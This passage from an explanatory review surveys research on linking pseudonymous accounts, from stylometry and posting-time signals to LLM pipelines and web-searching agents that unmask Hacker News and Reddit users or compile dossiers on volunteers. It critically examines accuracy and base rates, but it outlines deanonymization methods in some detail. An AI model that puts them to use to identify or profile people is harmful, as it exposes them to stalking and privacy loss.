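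Matching improved with more posts. The full model, trained and tested on samples of 8, 12 and 16 posts, ranked the true match in the top four for 42%, 59% and 70% of queries. Averaging the embeddings of single posts achieved only 24%, 33% and 40%. The trained model learns which posts to emphasise, so it may preserve some of the rare details that averaging hides.

Khan and colleagues also simulated banned users returning to a site. They selected 100 accounts with 100 posts each and tried to recognise them later among 5,000 accounts with only four posts each. All the posts in a test came from one subreddit, which removed community information and made topics more alike. Using text and posting hour, the model had an equal error rate of 13.2%, compared with 24.7% for Andrews and Bishop's model and 34.1% for TF-IDF. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 660 of the 5,000 accounts for each banned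 user, so it could shorten a moderator's list but would be too inaccurate for automatic bans.

### Models built for two different sites

Some researchers have trained neural networks on pairs of accounts from different sites. In 2017, Sandia National Laboratories' *Social Media Account Resolution and Verification* combined style, meaning and timing to compare Twitter accounts with accounts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One promising measure was how much smaller two texts become when a program compresses them together instead of separately. Texts that share many phrases compress well together.

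In *User identity linkage across social media via attentive time-aware user modeling*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2021) linked Instagram and Twitter accounts by their text and images. They observed that people tend to post similar things on different sites during the same period. Their model combines this synchrony with attention, a technique that lets a network learn how much weight to give each part of its input. The model should work well for people who post about the same events on every site, but it would help much less with Nora, who posts about her divorce only on one site and the drug shortages only on the other.

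*StyleLink* (Xu and Fung, 2025) combines writing style with the social graph, the network of who follows whom. The data covered about 5,000 users each on X and Foursquare, including 1,609 people with known accounts on both. The program computes 274 features of each user's writing style, such as word choice, punctuation, misspellings and abbreviations. A graph neural network then blends each user's features with those of the people they are connected to. The better-performing version learns which connections should count most. Another network uses the triplet loss and the known pairs to learn to convert one site's embeddings into the other's.

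When trained on 70% of the known pairs, StyleLink ranked the true match among the top ten for 57.5% of the remaining users. Xu and Fung then removed one group of style features at a time, which lowered this figure by at most 1.4 percentage points. This test doesn't show how well the social graph would do without any style features. StyleLink beat several older methods that used only the graph, but those methods also processed the graph differently.

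StyleLink ignores time stamps, which Xu and Fung left for future work. It also needs a list of connections on both sites, so it couldn't be used on Nora's forum account. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine time with place in *Correlation-Attention Masked Temporal Transformer for User Identity Linkage Using Heterogeneous Mobility Data*. Their model learns when check-ins on two sites coincide in both, building on the location and timing signals that Goga and colleagues combined in 2013.

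### Newer embeddings and larger searches

Better text models have since outperformed the older combinations of signals on Reddit. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) tested five embedding models in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, using the pool of 111,396 Reddit users and again 16 posts per sample. LUAR, a 2021 model that uses only text, put the true match in the top eight for 82% of queries, compared with 76% for Khan and colleagues' full model. A general-purpose text model reached only 15%.

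Two models designed to measure style independently of subject matter did even worse, at 8% and 9%. Part of LUAR's success may therefore come from topic, although the models also differed in training. None of these comparisons added posting times to LUAR, so it's unclear how much they would improve a strong text model.

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues focused on who gets wrongly accused. They counted how often each person appeared in the top ten for posts by someone else. With LUAR, 54 Reddit users appeared more than five times as often as expected from random rankings, and one appeared almost ten times as often. The people most at risk had embeddings close to the average of the whole pool. The same few people may keep coming up as suspects, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

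Short texts remain difficult to link. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on documents in ten languages, about half of them between 11 and 100 word pieces long. Each query was a single document, and the models had no special training for the benchmark. The best model ranked another document by the same author in the top five of 21,808 candidates for 25.8% of queries. This was modestly better than TF-IDF, a simple word-counting method, which reached 19.7%.

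Different models did best at ranking candidates and at judging pairs. A version of the language model Llama 3.1 judged pairs best, with the lowest equal error rate, 7.6%, but at the threshold that gives this rate, about 1,650 of the 21,808 candidates would pass as matches for each query. Huang and colleagues compared only embeddings and simpler text measures, not systems like those of Lermen and colleagues, in which a language model analyzes the posts themselves.

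Pair classifiers are still used, often with embeddings in place of hand-picked similarities. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025), a project to help investigators find trafficking victims, uses the similarity of two ads' embeddings to estimate whether the same person or group posted both. It trains on ads that its own linking process has already grouped, treating ads in the same group as having the same author and ads in different groups as having different authors. Some of those labels are probably wrong, since one person's ads could end up in two groups.

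*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) used a pair classifier on a much larger scale, to match nearly 300,000 Twitter accounts against 16.7 million accounts on Bluesky, a similar site. Checking every pair would have required about 5 trillion comparisons, so the program first used names and profile descriptions to select up to 10,000 candidates, then applied the trained classifier. On hand-labelled pairs, the classifier's macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, was 0.96 out of 1. But the method depends on names and descriptions that people chose to make public, and many of those who moved to Bluesky presumably wanted their old followers to find them.

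## Language models that link accounts from raw text

A pair classifier compares only the features its designer chose to measure, and the embedding models for Reddit were trained on posts from up to a million people. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can compare two accounts without special design or training for the task. It lists what one account's posts reveal about their author and compares that with what the other account reveals.

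### From free text to comparable facts

Suppose Nora writes on the forum, "Four hours hunting for a missing box of morphine, then home flat on my back into the wind." She doesn't mention her job or her bicycle. A program that counts words would record "morphine" and "wind". A person who had read a few of her other posts would probably guess that she works in a hospital pharmacy and rides a recumbent, and a language model can often make the same guess. The model can also record its guess in the same format as a fact stated outright in a profile, such as a job title.

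The two sites therefore no longer need to hold the same kind of data. A language model can compare a CV on one site with ten years of arguments about software on the other. The Netflix attack depended on both sites having film ratings, and Goga and colleagues' location signal depended on both having map coordinates.

A language model can also take into account how facts relate to one another. Unlike TF-IDF, it can count "saddle", "puncture" and "recumbent" as a single interest in cycling. If one account mentions three children and the other mentions having none, the model can treat that as a reason to reject the match. But no formula sets how much each fact counts, so it is hard to check why the model ranked one candidate above another. The model can generate an explanation, but it may not reflect what determined the ranking.

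Lermen and colleagues illustrate the comparison with invented reviews of a fictional film. The query account's review rates the film 7 out of 10 and praises one actor in a rooftop fight. Candidate A's review gives it 8 and praises the visuals. Candidate B's gives it 6 and praises the same actor and scene. Candidate C's gives it 3 and calls the actor wrong for the part. On ratings alone, A and B are equally close to the query account. In the illustration, the model picks B because of the shared details and treats C's opposite opinion of the actor as evidence against a match.

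### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues described a pipeline that makes such comparisons for thousands of accounts at a time. It has four stages.

In the extract stage, a language model condenses an account's posts into a short profile, keeping only what reveals something about the author. Nora's forum profile might list hospital pharmacy, a recumbent bicycle and a divorce.

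The search stage turns every profile into an embedding and shortlists the candidates closest to the query account by cosine similarity. In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely match. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair. The calibrate stage gives every proposed match a confidence score so that the pipeline can report only the strongest matches.

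The order of the stages reduces the computation needed. The largest test involved 987 query accounts and about 89,000 candidates, or nearly 88 million possible pairs. Having a language model read every pair would take far too much computation. Comparing embeddings takes little, and shortlisting 100 candidates for each query account left the model fewer than 100,000 candidate profiles to consider. The stronger model examined at most one pair for each query account.

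These scores are not probabilities, so Lermen and colleagues used their known pairs to find the threshold for each level of precision. Someone with no known pairs would have to choose a threshold without knowing its precision, and a threshold that works on one site can fail on another, as Tian and Rizoiu found with posting times.

### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

The largest test simulates someone who knows a person's name and career and wants to find that person's pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their biographies on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The candidate pool was about 89,000 active Hacker News users and included the true match for every LinkedIn profile.

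The links would have made the task trivial, so the researchers had a language model remove names, web addresses, social media handles and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side. The model also replaced the names of distinctive projects with general descriptions. It kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and colleagues' names, on the grounds that searching for any of these would not lead straight to the account's owner.

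For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method to careers. They recorded whether each person had each of 332 attributes, such as a programming language, a city or an employer, and calculated

similarity = total weight of the attributes both have / total weight of the attributes either has

weight of an attribute = 1 / log(1 + number of people who have it)

Suppose two profiles share a programming language that 50,000 people use and an employer that only 20 people have worked for, and one of the profiles also lists a city that 1,000 people mention. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.09, 0.33 and 0.15, so the similarity is 0.42 / 0.57, or about 0.74. The rare employer counts less than four times as much as the common language. It would count about 15 times as much if the weights were measured in bits, in a pool of 89,000. The older method may have done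 so badly partly because its weights differ so little.

The table gives recall at three levels of precision. "Effort" refers to how much working a model does before it answers.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning with low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
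| Search, then reasoning with high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full pipeline found the right account for about 445 of the 987 people and named a wrong one for about four. Extra effort made no difference at 90% precision but helped a good deal at 99%, where the model has to distinguish the right account from a very similar wrong account.

The contrast between 45.1% and 4.4% recall is the most striking in the table but also the least reliable. A recall of 4.4% is about 43 people, and adding one wrong match to 43 correct ones would drop precision below 99%. The figure therefore depends heavily on where the search's first wrong match fell when matches were ranked by confidence. The comparison is more reliable at 98% precision, where reasoning still roughly tripled recall, from 16.1% to 50.0%.

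The adapted Netflix method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, so it was somewhat more useful than the 0.1% figure suggests. But it gave almost no indication of which of its answers were right, so a user who demanded high precision would have had to discard nearly all of them.

### How many films it takes

Career details are unusually identifying, and LinkedIn profiles are built around them. With a second dataset, Lermen and colleagues restricted the pipeline to a single subject, films. They took 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 had posted in both the site's largest film community and at least one of five smaller ones, such as those for horror films or film details. They treated each user's posts in the large community as one account and that user's posts in the smaller communities as another.

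A language model turned the posts into lists of film titles, ratings and dates. Few people on Reddit give a film a score out of ten, so the model usually had to estimate the rating from what they wrote. The researchers kept only people who had mentioned at least one film in both halves, and for nearly half of these people, exactly one film appeared in both.

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
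|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The pipeline was about 15 times as likely to find someone who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both places as someone with one film in common. But only 241 people (2.5% of the total) had discussed that many, and the pipeline missed more than nine in ten of the people in the test. Longer posts probably explain part of the rise, since people who mention more films tend to write more, which gives the model more details to compare for each film.

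Even the top group was much harder to match than the subscribers in the Netflix simulations, where the outsider's knowledge came from the records themselves. The Reddit users wrote different posts for different readers, and nobody had recorded a true rating.

Reasoning effort mattered more here than in the LinkedIn test. At 90% precision, the model found 5.2% of people with low effort and 8.5% with high effort. At 99% precision, it found 1.4% with low effort and 2.8% with high effort.

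### Reddit histories a year apart

The third dataset simulates someone who abandons one account and later opens another. Lermen and colleagues chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments. They split each user's history in two, deleted the year of comments around the split, and required at least 100 comments in each remaining half. The gap makes it unlikely that both halves cover the same news story or the same bad week, which can easily happen when an account is split at random.

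The task was to match 5,000 earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000. The remaining 5,000 in the pool came from other people. The table shows what each stage added.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Extract, search and reason | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
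| All four stages | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The full pipeline could match more than a third of people across the gap with 99% precision. The search stage ranked the true match first for about 60% of people and in the top 15 for about 80%. The model chose only from those 15, so the pipeline could find at most about 80% of people.

The last stage produced the largest gain at high precision. Embedding similarity was a poor guide to whether a match was correct. When the researchers mixed in accounts with no true match and ranked all the accounts by their best similarity score, the ranking was barely better than random at separating accounts with a true match from those without one.

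They replaced the similarity score with a tournament. In each round, a language model looked at two proposed matches, each made up of a query account and its chosen candidate, and judged which was more plausible. The program then updated a strength rating for every proposal, using a standard model of contests:

P(match i beats match j) = rᵢ / (rᵢ + rⱼ)

A proposal with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Each round compared proposals with similar records, as in a chess tournament. Fifteen rounds took about 37,500 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 12.5 million. The final ratings raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%.

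A tournament needs multiple entries, so it can help an organization link thousands of accounts at once but is of no use to someone with one target. It also did not improve results on every dataset. On the film data, replacing the confidence scores with a tournament cut recall at 90% precision from almost 9% to under 4%. The researchers point out that the tournament used a much weaker model than the one that produced the confidence scores.

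The older method's near-zero figures need some care because in this test it saw only which communities each person had posted in, not their text. Lermen and colleagues did not compare their pipeline with an embedding model trained to recognize authors, such as LUAR, so their results do not measure how far it would beat one on the same people.

### Content did most of the work

All three tests relied mainly on what people revealed about themselves. The LinkedIn profiles included jobs and schools, while the film profiles contained only reviews. For the year-apart test, the model listed lasting facts such as a home town, an occupation, a hobby or a firm political view. Lermen and colleagues contrast this approach with stylometry and suggest combining the two in future work.

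None of the tests used a timeprint. A LinkedIn profile has no posting hours to compare, and the year-long gap rules out synchrony between the two halves of a Reddit history. The film profiles did include dates, so two accounts that discussed the same film in the same week may have gained from it. The older method used the dates too, scoring each shared film by how close the ratings and dates were:

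score = √( e^(−difference in rating) × e^(−difference in days / 40) )

Two reviews that gave a film the same rating 40 days apart would score about 0.61, while two that did so on the same day would score 1. But nobody reran the test without dates, so how much the dates contributed is unknown.

Emotional tone played an even smaller part. In the year-apart test, the researchers left sarcasm, informality and similar habits out of the profiles because too many people share them. The model did use tone in the film test, where it had to judge from the wording how much someone liked a film. Liking a film is an attitude to a particular topic, like Nora's complaints about her football club, and the researchers reported no separate figure for it.

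It is also unclear which kinds of content mattered most, because the researchers did not remove details such as home towns and hobbies from the profiles one at a time and compare the results. On Reddit, the model's input also included the community each comment came from. Posting in a forum for one small city or one rare illness reveals a lot about an author, whatever the comment says. Nora's microblog and discussion forum have no such labels, so her accounts would probably be harder to link than two halves of a Reddit history with the same amount of text.

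Posting time might still help link accounts. If Nora and another pharmacist with a recumbent bicycle both seemed to match an account, their posting hours could distinguish them. Posting time would matter less for someone whose home town, job and hobby already fit only one candidate. The tests do not show how common each situation is.

The amount of text is another limit. The people whom the pipeline matched across a year had each left at least 100 comments before that year and at least 100 after it. In a plain-language summary, Lermen and colleagues write that language models can infer where people live, what they do and what interests them "from a handful of comments", but this is only attribute disclosure, which does not by itself link two accounts.

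### An agent that searches the web

In the three tests above, the researchers supplied a list of candidates, which a forum member wondering who Nora is would not have. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tested an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. Their agent could search the web, read the results and base its next search on them. It started from a pseudonymous profile and had to either name the real person or abstain.

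The main test used 338 Hacker News users whose identities the researchers knew. As in the LinkedIn test, they first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) with 90% precision, which implies about 25 wrong names and 87 abstentions. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

Two smaller tests on Reddit users gave lower figures. One covered academics whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers hid from the agent. The other covered people who had posted their own LinkedIn addresses while asking for advice on their CVs.

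| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | about 25 | about 87 | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

Without direct identifiers, the career group's text mostly discussed software jobs in general terms, so little distinguished one engineer from another. An academic's research interests are much more distinctive, since only a few people may work on a given problem. The academics were named twice as often, but more than a quarter of the names were wrong. Both groups are too small for exact conclusions. With ten names given in the career group, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

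The agent also identified people from interviews. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, without their names. Tianshi Li had already used a web-searching model to identify 6 of 24 scientists in the collection by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues replicated that result with their own agent. It took minutes per person, and they estimate that a human investigator would need hours.

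Language models that can identify people from one kind of document may not be able to do so from another. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus tested models on anonymized court decisions in 2024. Lermen and colleagues note that even the best models struggled with these decisions, although they had identified many people from Wikipedia text. In court decisions, unlike forum accounts, an official has deliberately removed the identifying details.

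### What a search costs

At $1 to $4 a search, running the agent on all 338 Hacker News users would cost $338 to $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 people it identified correctly. This leaves out the cost of building the agent and of checking its answers, and an investigator who has to be sure would need to do some checking.

These prices weaken practical obscurity. An organization could search for the owners of 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000, even if it had no reason to suspect most of them. If the Hacker News results held for those accounts, which is far from certain, the agent would correctly identify about 6,700 people and misidentify about 740.

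Users of the four-stage pipeline must pay to profile every account in the pool before the first search, but can reuse those profiles for every later query. The agent has no such preparation cost and needs no collection of accounts. It suits a person with one target, while the pipeline suits an organization that already holds data on many people.

### Dossiers on people whose names are known

An agent can also start from the person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built one that writes a dossier on someone from sources that anyone can query online. The agent begins with a name and enough other information to tell the person from namesakes, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The subjects were consenting volunteers.

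Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent matched the investigators' results at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers also rated the dossiers about themselves as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work.

The agent occasionally found things that volunteers thought they had kept private, such as evidence of affairs, relatives nobody had mentioned publicly, and home addresses. In one dossier, it combined dates that were harmless on their own and found that two relationships had overlapped.

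Matching the investigators is less impressive than it may sound. Antipov reports that this meant answering only a little over half of the questions correctly, and that the comparison covered just a handful of volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools, but they could not interview anyone or visit a place, as they might in an ordinary case. However, the agent clearly outperformed them when it had a larger budget. The 30-hour figure is also only the volunteers' guess, and most of them presumably do not investigate people for a living.

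Nearly all the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In one case the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and listed the cat as the volunteer's sister, a linkage error that attached a real account to a person who does not exist. Other errors can do more damage in a long document that is mostly right. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a dossier that wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements.

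The study is most relevant to the stalker who already knows Nora and wants to find her forum account. 爱范儿 reports that the agent found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years. An agent can therefore find such an account, but a score for questions about family, relationships and location doesn't measure how often it does. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many volunteers had anonymous accounts, how many of those the agent found and how many accounts it assigned to the wrong person. A search that starts from Nora's name also doesn't test whether an agent could identify her from her forum posts. The 338 Hacker News searches are better evidence for that.

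One of the agent's methods was to infer time zones from Git commits, the dated records programmers save when they change their code. These records usually include the local time and its difference from UTC, so they can show a time zone directly, which a timeprint cannot.

### Withheld code and independent checks

Lermen and colleagues did not release their matching code or processed datasets, because the data describe real people and the code would have made it trivial to attempt the same attack on truly anonymous accounts. They published the results anyway because the models they used were already on sale, and they thought users, websites and lawmakers should know what those models could do. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues also kept the details of their agent private.

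Withholding the code makes the results harder to check, because other researchers can't rerun the tests on the same accounts to look for mistakes or add a stronger baseline such as LUAR. They would have to collect new ground truth and build their own system, and if their results differed, the cause could be the data, the system or the underlying model. The interview experiments come closest to an independent check, because Li and, separately, Lermen and colleagues built agents that identified people from the same collection.

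The models also keep changing, and the February paper used ones from late 2025. Greater reasoning effort raised recall in both tests that varied it, which suggests that more capable models would link more accounts. It is less clear how much of the original success came from reasoning about the evidence, because some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts may have been in the models' training data.

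## Why test results may not hold for real accounts

To test a method for linking accounts, researchers need to know which accounts belong to the same person. People who succeed in keeping two accounts separate don't tell them. Only Nora knows that she owns both of her accounts, for example, so researchers could hardly have used them in a test. Researchers have therefore mostly tested their methods on accounts whose owners revealed the connection themselves, or on single accounts that the researchers split in two.

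### People who are not hiding

Many known pairs come from people who listed their other accounts on a public profile. These people want readers to find both accounts, so they tend to fill in their profiles and keep them consistent.

In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga and a new group of colleagues compared people found through links on Google Plus with a more typical group. They found the second group by running a spam network's mailing list through the social networks' friend-finding tools. On Twitter, 96% of the Google Plus group had a profile photo, compared with 69% of the email group. At 95% precision, the same type of classifier found 50% of the true Twitter and Facebook pairs in the Google Plus group but only 19% in the email group.

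The tools could pair two accounts in the email group only if their owner had registered both with the same address. People who wanted to keep their accounts separate would probably have used different addresses, so even this group is likely to leave them out.

Treating accounts with the same username as a pair also over-represents people who aren't hiding. Some of these pairs belong to different people, so their labels are wrong, and a program that correctly rejects one is marked down for missing a match.

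Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the Hacker News profiles they used, but the owners had already written freely. Someone who is happy to be identified has no reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Known pairs of accounts are especially scarce on sites where people discuss sensitive matters. One example in Halimi and Ayday's *Efficient Quantification of Profile Matching Risk in Social Networks Using Belief Propagation* (2020) is PatientsLikeMe, a network for people with illnesses. They expected their method to work about as well there if people shared similar attributes on both sites. But they also thought these users would be more cautious and mostly leave subtler clues, such as interests, posting times, tone and writing style. In their other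 2020 study, they matched very few people using a similar set of clues, so their expectation seems too optimistic.

### Two halves of one account

Splitting one account in two avoids selecting people who want others to find them. But both halves have the same audience and follow the same site's customs, whereas Nora writes for colleagues on one site and strangers on the other.

Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, tested how well a program can identify authors across sites by their writing style. They collected text from people who had written at least 10,000 words on each of two sites and divided it into 500-word documents. The program had to pick the author of each document from up to 50 people. It was 83.5% accurate when trained on text from the same site and 34.3% accurate when trained on text from the other site. Better methods raised the second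 figure to as much as 70%, but one of them relied on knowing that everyone in the test had an account on both sites, which an outsider usually would not know.

Accuracy also fell in a much larger test. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a program picked the right author from 100,000 about 20% of the time when the known and unknown posts came from one blog. When they came from two blogs by the same person, it was right about 12% of the time.

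The best counterexample comes from a Twitter study by Almishari and colleagues. They first split each person's account in two and tested whether a program could match the halves. Using only the frequencies of two-letter combinations, the program ranked the right half first for up to 95% of 8,262 people. Because critics could call this test artificial, the researchers also searched the web for people who had written about having several Twitter accounts, and found 14. Most had a general personal account and another about a particular subject, such as politics or sport. Given more than 20 tweets from one account, the program ranked the other first for all 14 people, even with more than 8,000 other people's accounts among the candidates.

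Keeping accounts to different subjects doesn't always prevent them from being linked. The program linked the accounts of all 14 people, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 77%. The 14 people had also made their accounts public, and both accounts were on the same site. The strangers' tweets dated from 2009, while the researchers downloaded the 14 people's most recent tweets, apparently some years later. The program may therefore have succeeded partly by distinguishing newer tweets from older ones.

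Overdorf and Greenstadt also tested three accounts whose owners had kept their identities secret and later acknowledged them. They used only text from the secret period, and for each account the program chose among ten authors, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The basic program attributed 70% of one account's documents to the right person, but only 3% and 0% for the other two. A method that averaged results over many documents got 100% on the first account and zero on the others. All three owners had adopted a persona or a different style, which earlier research had found makes identification harder. Three accounts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that average accuracy on willing participants is a poor predictor of accuracy on one person who is hiding.

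*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) offers a larger collection of deceptive writing. Sockpuppets are extra accounts that someone runs while posing as another person, and the people running these accounts did not know that anyone would study what they wrote. But such a collection can include only people whom someone suspected, so it will miss the most successful deceivers.

### People who post too little

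Most studies drop people with few posts, and this can exclude nearly everyone. Almishari and colleagues started with 15.9 million Twitter accounts and about six months of tweets:

| Tweets in the period | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 73% |
| 50 or more | 9.5% |
| 300 or more | 1.4% |
| 2,000 or more | 0.05% |

The 95% result applies to the bottom row. Accuracy was 87% for a sample of people with 300 to 400 tweets. The researchers left for future work all accounts with fewer than 300 tweets, which made up more than 98% of accounts. Overdorf and Greenstadt similarly collected data on thousands of people who used both Twitter and a blog, but only about 200 of them had written enough.

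Lermen and colleagues tested matching on Reddit histories split into two parts a year apart. For each person, they chose the split date that made the smaller part as large as possible, which probably gave them more text to match than real accounts would. Someone who abandons an account and later opens another is unlikely to do so at the time that leaves the most text in the smaller account.

These filters do keep some of the people with the most to lose. The 0.05% of accounts in the bottom row wrote about 7% of all the tweets. A person who has discussed her divorce and her employer for years has revealed more than someone with ten posts, and has also given a program more data to analyze. The published results therefore apply more to Nora than to a typical account.

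### Lookalikes in a full-sized network

A test pool with too few people who resemble the query account's owner can also inflate results, as the 2015 reliability study shows. Goga and colleagues took 850 people with known Twitter and Facebook accounts and trained classifiers on names, usernames, locations, photos and shared friends. When the only candidates for each Twitter account were the 850 Facebook accounts, the best classifiers found over 90% of the true pairs at 95% precision.

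The researchers then used Facebook's search to find people with the same or similar names, an average of 320 for each Twitter account. This pool was smaller, but matching accounts within it was much harder. One of the best classifiers from the easy test had a precision of 4.5% and found 23% of the pairs. Another kept its precision at 95% but found only 15% of the pairs. Retraining it with lookalikes among the examples raised the share it found to 19%.

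Test results may not hold for real accounts because names are less distinctive than they seem in a small sample. For 60% of the Twitter accounts, someone else had a Facebook account with exactly the same real name. Goga and colleagues got their best result by assuming that each person had at most one Facebook account and comparing the top candidate with the runner-up. If both looked plausible, the program was more likely to leave the account unmatched. This method matched 29% of pairs at 95% precision. Paid human judges, choosing from the ten most similar accounts, matched 40% of people and got 4% wrong.

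This study used profile attributes, most of which Nora's forum account lacks. But different people can also resemble each other in topics, posting times and tone. Nora might be the only hospital pharmacist who cycles in a random pool of 10,000 people, but there could be hundreds in a whole country.

Lermen and colleagues tested larger pools by repeating their LinkedIn search with different numbers of Hacker News accounts. The table gives recall at 90% precision. The last two rows are extrapolations.

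| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

With reasoning, recall fell by only 13 percentage points while the pool grew 89-fold. To extend the results, the researchers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the pool size N:

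recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the result by about nine points. The researchers made a similar forecast for the Reddit histories a year apart, estimating that the full pipeline would still find about 35% of people among a million candidates. They based that forecast on pools of only 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and warned of large margins of error.

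Straight-line forecasts of this kind have often been inaccurate. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) compared several ways of predicting how accuracy falls as a pool grows, using 476 measured curves. Straight lines and other simple curves produced both large overestimates and large underestimates. In one example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A straight line would predict 61% for a pool of 10,000, while Rocher and colleagues' model predicts 21%. Their model's forecasts for pools ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points.

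Their model predicts top-1 accuracy when the system must always name a match, so it can't be used directly to correct Lermen and colleagues' figures. The LinkedIn forecast for a million candidates seems plausible, because that is only 11 times the largest pool tested and recall had been falling at about the predicted rate. The forecast for 100 million is little more than a guess, because that is more than 1,100 times the largest pool tested.

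### When most accounts have no match

Most tests, including the *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study*, use only query accounts that have a match. A real searcher can't limit the search to such accounts. If a hospital compares a forum's members with its own staff, most of the members will work somewhere else and have no match.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

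precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the match rate, and TPR, the true-positive rate, is another name for recall. FMR, the wrong-match rate, is the share of query accounts with a match for which the program names the wrong account. FPIR, the false-alarm rate, is the share of query accounts without a match for which the program names any account.

Suppose a program has a true-positive rate of 0.50, a wrong-match rate of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. The table shows what happens if someone runs it on 10,000 query accounts.

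| Match rate | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 1% | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The program performs equally well in every row. It produces 200 wrong names each time, but fewer right ones as the match rate falls. A test with a match rate of 100% would give the 96% figure, but at a match rate of 1%, four out of five names the program produced would be wrong.

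The 2015 reliability study by Goga and colleagues shows the problem with measured rates. When the researchers removed every true match from the pool, their best method still returned a match for 1% of the Twitter accounts. About half of these were real errors, and the rest were duplicate accounts or impersonations. The researchers reasonably called the method reliable when there is no match to find. In the original test, it had 29% recall and 95% precision. With those figures and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, however, the formula gives a precision of only about 36% at a match rate of 1%.

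Lermen and colleagues used the Reddit histories to estimate how well the program would work at low match rates. They ran 5,000 query accounts with a match in the pool and 5,000 without one, measured the three rates, and used the formula to calculate results for other match rates. They left out the tournament because it compares query accounts with one another, so each match rate would have needed a new run. They estimated that the program could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision even if only one query account in 10,000 had a match.

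That estimate requires measuring the false alarm rate more finely than 5,000 accounts allow. At that match rate, a million query accounts would include 100 with a match, and the program would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong name. A single false alarm among the 5,000 unmatched accounts would correspond to 200 in a million, so the estimate must use a threshold at which there were none. But even with no false alarms in 5,000 tries, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, or 600 in a million. Precision would then be about 1.5%.

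Some true matches stood out from thousands of false ones in the experiment, but this doesn't show that a searcher could trust the program's answers when true matches are that rare.

### Do false-positive rates carry over?

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but argue that the false-positive rate should hold for real accounts. They see no reason why a well-calibrated program, whose confidence scores reflect how often it is right, would make more wrong guesses about an average internet user than about the people in their tests. A cautious person reveals less, so the program should be less confident and decline to guess.

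This is plausible, but the calibration may not hold for other groups of people. A threshold fitted to talkative programmers may be too low for people whose posts contain only common details. Even within the study, the web-searching agent gave wrong names more often for the Reddit academics than for the other two groups, although there were few academics.

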